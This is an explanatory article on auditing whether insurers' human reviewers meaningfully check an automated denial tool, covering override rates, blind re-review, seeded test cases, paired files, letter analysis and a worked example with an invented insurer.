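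A log showing that the reviewer never opened a document is stronger evidence, if the log is complete. The reviewer may have read the notes in a hospital's online portal, on paper or when working on the case earlier, or heard their contents in a call with the treating doctor. If the auditor checks for these and finds nothing, she can conclude that the reviewer didn't read the notes, even if the denial letter cites them, but no comparable record can prove that a reviewer thought about what she read.

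If the medical director in the wheelchair case had also kept the doctor's notes open for nine minutes, the log might not show whether she weighed them against the tool's result or only searched them for a reason to agree with it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking review times alongside the rate of corrections and the reasons for them, and examining individual cases. In this case, the auditor could compare the reasons in the denial with what the physiotherapist and the doctor wrote.

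## How can an auditor test whether reviewers use their own judgment?

An auditor can test whether a patient's notes affected a reviewer's decision by comparing the reviewer's decisions with an independent clinician's, or by checking whether the reviewer's decisions change when the file changes. The auditor can run some of these tests on old cases, but others need the insurer's cooperation and only show how reviewers make decisions during the test period.

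### Overrides compared with errors

The override rate is the share of the tool's recommendations that reviewers change before the insurer issues the decision. It is easy to calculate because the auditor needs only the tool's original output and the final decision for each case. To study wrongful denials, she should count only proposed denials that reviewers turned into approvals. An insurer could report a much higher rate by including edits to the wording of letters. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed protocol for work that people share with AI agents, has a field that distinguishes changes in wording from changes to the decision itself.

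Suppose a tool proposes 10,000 denials and reviewers change 40 of them to approvals, an override rate of 0.4 percent. That looks bad, but it proves nothing by itself. If the tool was wrong in exactly those 40 cases, the reviewers caught every error. If it was wrong in 800, they caught at most 5 percent:

*highest possible catch rate = overrides ÷ wrong recommendations = 40 ÷ 800 = 5%*

The true catch rate is lower if some of the 40 overrides were mistakes. Ghanem proposes a similar comparison for software security and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. That conclusion is too strong when the reviewer has seen few cases. If a tool makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who has seen only 200 has probably had nothing to correct.

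Reviewers can also override a tool's decision, or let it stand, for reasons that have little to do with the tool's accuracy. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used a profiling tool that sorted unemployed people into three groups and limited the help each group could request. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the person's expectations. An adjustment made for that reason doesn't show that staff had assessed the case.

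*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), reports that a handbook told the Polish staff that the system recorded every change, and that the staff, fearing punishment, rarely overrode a profile. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. A low override rate can therefore mean that the tool is good, that the reviewers are inattentive, or that they disagree with the tool but don't dare to override it.

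### Blind re-review

The figure of 800 errors has to come from somewhere. The best source is blind re-review, a second decision on the same file by someone who sees neither the tool's output nor the first decision. The auditor would:

1. Obtain the full list of the tool's recommendations and draw a random sample of proposed denials, including those that reviewers changed.
2. Add some proposed approvals, so that the clinicians can't assume the insurer refused every request.
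3. Remove the tool's output, the reviewer's notes, the decision letter and any document that arrived after the decision.
4. Give each file, with the coverage criteria that applied at the time, to two outside clinicians who work separately.
5. Compare their answers and ask a third clinician to decide where they differ.

The inspector general's 2022 review of Medicare Advantage denials lacked the second step.

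If the two clinicians each spend ten minutes on every file, reviewing 500 proposed denials and 200 proposed approvals takes about 233 hours in total. Blind re-review is therefore expensive, though less so than a typical lawsuit.

Imagine that both clinicians would approve 30 of the 500 proposed denials and that they disagree about another 40. They agree on 460, or 92 percent, which sounds excellent. But if each of them denies 90 percent of the files, they would agree on 82 percent by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

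*kappa = (92% − 82%) ÷ (100% − 82%) = 0.56*

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa here is 0.56, and the clinicians disagreed on 40 of the 70 denials that at least one of them considered wrong. Depending on who is right about those 40, between 30 and 70 of the 500 denials were wrong, which corresponds to 600 to 1,400 of the full 10,000.

If the third clinician would approve ten of the disputed files, the total is 40 errors in 500 files, or 8 percent, which suggests 800 errors in all 10,000. Sampling error leaves a range of roughly 560 to 1,040, so the reviewers' 40 overrides amount to at most 4 to 7 percent of the errors. The auditor can say that the reviewers caught very few of the errors, even without an exact count.

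An auditor needs to assess the disputed files separately, because a reviewer who agrees with the tool about a borderline case hasn't necessarily failed to use their own judgment. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes an audit of test data for rule-based decisions in which the checkers recorded why they settled each disagreement as they did. They also distinguished ambiguous cases from cases with too little evidence to determine the answer. An insurance auditor could use the same practice to separate close clinical questions from missing documents.

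Blind re-review measures the quality of a decision but not the effort the reviewer put into it. The auditor can learn more about the reviewers by having them decide some closed cases without the tool, as both AP and Ghanem recommend. If they approve most of the wrongly denied requests on their own but accept the same denials when the tool proposes them, they are able to judge these cases but aren't using that ability.

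### Seeded cases

An auditor can place seeded cases, which are test cases with a known wrong recommendation, among a reviewer's ordinary work. She can use closed cases that independent clinicians would approve, with the identifying details changed. She also adds correct proposed denials, because otherwise a reviewer who approved everything would get a perfect score.

If reviewers catch none of 60 seeded errors, their true catch rate could still be above zero. With a true rate of *p*, the probability of missing all 60 is (1 − *p*)^60. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, makes this probability equal to 5 percent:

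*(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%*

The true share of errors that reviewers catch is therefore below about 5 percent. Ten cases would be far too few to show this, because a team that catches a quarter of all errors will sometimes miss ten in a row.

The calculation assumes that the 60 errors are independent. Sixty versions of the same mistake mostly test one gap in knowledge, and if all 60 cases come in one batch, a reviewer may approve them with a single click. The auditor should spread the errors over different services, weeks and reviewers. If six doctors get ten cases each, the result describes the team and can't show that any particular doctor catches nothing.

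Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than the tool's own. Ghanem suggests dividing the rate at which a checker misses the machine's own errors by the rate at which it misses planted ones. In the example above, reviewers missed at least 95 percent of the tool's errors. If they missed only 60 percent of the seeded ones, the ratio would be about 1.6. That would mean either that the auditor's errors were more obvious or that the reviewers tend to overlook the same things as the tool. An audit that used only seeded cases would make the reviewers look much better at catching the tool's errors than they are.

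The test cases should belong to fictitious members, so that no real claimant gets a wrong recommendation. The system should stop each case after the reviewer decides, before it sends a letter or changes a payment. A conscientious reviewer may call the treating doctor, so the auditor needs someone to answer as that doctor. Sixty cases at ten minutes each take ten hours, and real patients will wait longer unless the insurer adds staff time. The EDPS advises planting errors only when this neither affects individuals nor makes the reviewers perform worse.

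Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when. AP warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm, so an insurer would do better to use the first results to judge its process than to discipline individuals. It should also keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly. If reviewers miss nearly all the test cases, the insurer has good reason to recheck the real denials they signed in the same weeks.

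### Paired files

Seeded cases show whether reviewers catch errors. Paired files show more directly whether the medical record influences them.

If a plan covers a knee MRI only after six weeks of physiotherapy, an auditor can prepare two versions of one request, with identical codes and the same proposed denial. In the notes for the first version, the doctor writes that the patient completed eight weeks of physiotherapy without improving. In the notes for the second, the doctor writes that the patient hasn't started it. The auditor randomly assigns each reviewer one version. Reviewers who read the notes should approve the first version and deny the second, while those who look only at the codes and the recommendation will treat both alike.

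The auditor measures the difference between the two approval rates. If reviewers approve 70 percent of the first versions and 10 percent of the second, the notes clearly matter. If they approve 4 percent of each, the notes made no detectable difference. A reviewer's general strictness or generosity doesn't distort the comparison much, because it affects both versions.

Good pairs take a long time to write because the physiotherapy may also appear in a referral letter or a bill. A careful reviewer who notices the contradiction might reasonably ask for more information instead of deciding. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* describes a way to check such edits. Three people examined 400 random pairs from a set of 6,913 and judged whether each edit had changed the intended condition and left the others alone. They did not see the expected answer or one another's judgments, and they learned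 what the edit was supposed to do only after giving their first opinion on the condition it targeted. Clinicians could check an auditor's paired files in the same way.

The auditor also has to keep the tool's output fixed. If the tool reads the notes, its recommendation may change with the edit, and a reviewer who merely copies the recommendation will seem to have read the file. A summary that mentions the physiotherapy causes the same problem.

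### Written reasons

An auditor can easily search denial letters and reviewers' notes from old cases. The auditor takes a random sample, ignores standard wording, and traces each remaining factual statement to its source. A reviewer can write "Your diagnosis is not on our list" from the diagnosis code alone, but needs the file to write that the therapist saw the patient walk 50 meters alone on May 3. Text-comparison software can then find passages that recur word for word in other letters.

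Identical wording in letters is suspicious when it describes the clinical findings of patients with different conditions. It is less so when 100 people ask for the same excluded cosmetic procedure, since they may properly receive the same explanation. Copied mistakes are better evidence than repeated wording. If the medical file gives a patient's age as 76, but the tool's summary and the letter both give it as 67, the reviewer probably relied on the summary.

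A detailed letter used to be fair evidence that somebody had read the file. Now a language model can write one in seconds, with dates and quotations from the notes, even if no person has considered the case. Case-specific reasons therefore show only that a person or a program processed the file, though a lack of such reasons still counts against the insurer.

An auditor needs the drafts a reviewer was shown to tell whether she used her own judgment. An override record under *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* keeps the original version, the changes, the result, the reviewer, her reason and the time. The insurer should keep the original draft even when the reviewer changes nothing, because she may not have read it. It could also require her to write a sentence of her own before she sees the draft.

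### Interviews, targets and pay

Interviews can explain a test result. They work best when the questions are about particular events:

- When did you last overrule the tool, and what happened afterward?
- Could you show me what you open first when a case like this one arrives?
- How many cases must you finish in a day, and what happens if you don't?
- Whose approval do you need to disagree?
- Has anybody told you that you approve too many requests?

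The auditor should talk to reviewers without their managers present and include some who have left. She should also request the training slides, job descriptions, performance dashboards, bonus plans, discipline records and any savings targets in the vendor's contract. With enough data, she can check whether reviewers who approve more requests than colleagues with similar cases get worse ratings or smaller bonuses.

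The Polish job centers show why auditors should look at training. AP cites research in which a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves. An auditor who checked only whether staff had permission to change a profile would have missed this warning.

Reviewers' opinions of a tool are a poor guide to how they use it. In an official evaluation cited by GISWatch, 44 percent of the Polish staff called the tool useless for their everyday work, yet for many the computer's decision was final. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies four kinds of factors that shaped how Polish staff oversaw the tool: policy, organization, professionalism and technology. Only the technological factors would be visible on a reviewer's screen.

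In interviews, people may tell an auditor what their employer wants to hear, and those who left after a dispute may exaggerate, so interviews shouldn't outweigh a clear result from seeded cases or paired files.

### Who already uses these tests?

The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist gives the error detection rate and override frequency as examples of indicators for human oversight. Under the checklist, institutions should also document how often reviewers agree and sample a share of decision logs, for example 10 percent. Under *Human review*, part of the guidance on auditing AI from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, organizations should log overrides with the reasons, state the sample size and acceptable error rate of their tests, and be able to re-review decisions if one reviewer makes errors.

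The AP calls the rate at which reviewers reject recommendations only a starting point for further investigation. It also suggests seeded tests, or "mystery shopping". Neither the EDPS nor the ICO says how many errors reviewers must catch, so an organization could adopt every indicator and still set a very low standard.

Investigators have used some of these methods on real benefit decisions. The US inspector general and Michigan's unemployment agency both re-reviewed old cases, though neither review was blind. Idaho's figures showed how often reconsideration raised a budget, and researchers in Poland studied the staff who used the profiling tool. The closest thing to a seeded test happened by accident in Allegheny County, where De-Arteaga and colleagues could see how screeners reacted to miscalculated scores, but those screeners worked in child protection. Insurers may test their own staff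 with seeded cases or paired files without publishing the results. Publishing them would answer critics better than repeating that a doctor makes every decision.

### An audit of an imaginary insurer

Lakeshore Health, an invented insurer, uses a tool that proposed 10,000 denials in six months. Of these, 7,000 were for scans and 3,000 for nursing care after a hospital stay. A medical director made the final decision on each one. Before looking at any results, the auditor defines four grades:

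- **No review:** nobody considers or separately acts on the individual case before the denial.
- **Nominal review:** a person signs each denial, but decisions hardly respond to facts in the file.
- **Partial review:** decisions respond to the file for some kinds of cases or some reviewers, but reviewers still miss many plain errors.
- **Meaningful review:** competent reviewers have the information, time and authority they need, and they catch at least 80 percent of plain errors.

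The auditor chose the 80 percent figure herself, and another auditor might defend 70 or 90. She has to set it in advance so that the results don't influence her choice.

The auditor analyzes scans and nursing care separately. For each, two outside clinicians re-review 400 proposed denials mixed with 150 proposed approvals. Over the next three months, she gives reviewers 60 proposed denials seeded with errors, alongside correct ones, and 50 paired files. She also reads 200 denial letters.

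| | Scans | Nursing care |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed denials found wrong | 32 of 400 (8%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| Estimated errors among all proposed denials | 560 | 450 |
| Proposed denials that reviewers changed to approvals | 28 | 270 |
| Highest possible catch rate | 5% | 60% |
| Seeded errors caught | 0 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Paired files approved with the decisive fact | 2 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Paired files approved without it | 2 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
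| Letters citing a fact found only in the file | 184 of 200 | 150 of 200 |

The letters about scans look the best but are misleading. Saved drafts show that a language model wrote them and the doctors almost never changed a word. Access logs show that the doctors rarely opened the medical records. Results from the seeded cases and paired files match the logs, so the auditor grades this work as nominal review. She doesn't choose "no review", because a doctor opened each case separately and occasionally disagreed with the tool.

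For nursing care, the outside clinicians also check all 270 overrides and agree with 243 of them. The catch rate is therefore about 54 percent, close to the 55 percent in the seeded cases. These reviewers evidently read files and act on them, but they miss too many errors to meet her standard.

Interviews suggest that reviewers missed errors because they need a manager's approval to extend a stay by more than a week. They can make shorter extensions themselves. They caught 24 of the 30 seeded errors that they could correct alone, but only nine of the 30 that needed approval. The grade is partial review, and the reviewers seem to lack authority more than skill. Longer stays may also be harder to judge, so Lakeshore should suspend the approval rule for a few months and repeat the test to see whether the rule is the cause.

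The auditor keeps the grades for scans and nursing care separate. Across both, the reviewers caught at most 30 percent of the tool's errors, but that combined figure doesn't accurately describe their performance on either one.

### What the grade means for one patient

The nominal grade makes it likely that nobody weighed the notes of a patient whose scan Lakeshore refused, but it doesn't show that she should have had the scan. The outside clinicians agreed with 92 percent of the proposed scan denials. If the law entitles her to individual consideration, she may have a valid complaint even if a proper review would have reached the same answer. To show what happened in her own case, she would need its access log, the drafts of her letter and the reviewer's notes.

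A department's good grade wouldn't show whether a particular case was properly reviewed, because a doctor in a well-run department can still sign a file without reading it. One careless denial is also not enough evidence that the whole department is careless.

The remedies differ too. A patient who proves that nobody considered her request should get a new decision. A nominal grade for 7,000 proposed denials is a reason to re-decide all of Lakeshore's scan denials, whether or not the patients appealed. The auditor estimates that more than 500 of those denials were wrong, but her sample identifies only about 30 of the patients. Lakeshore should correct their cases immediately, before she finishes the audit.
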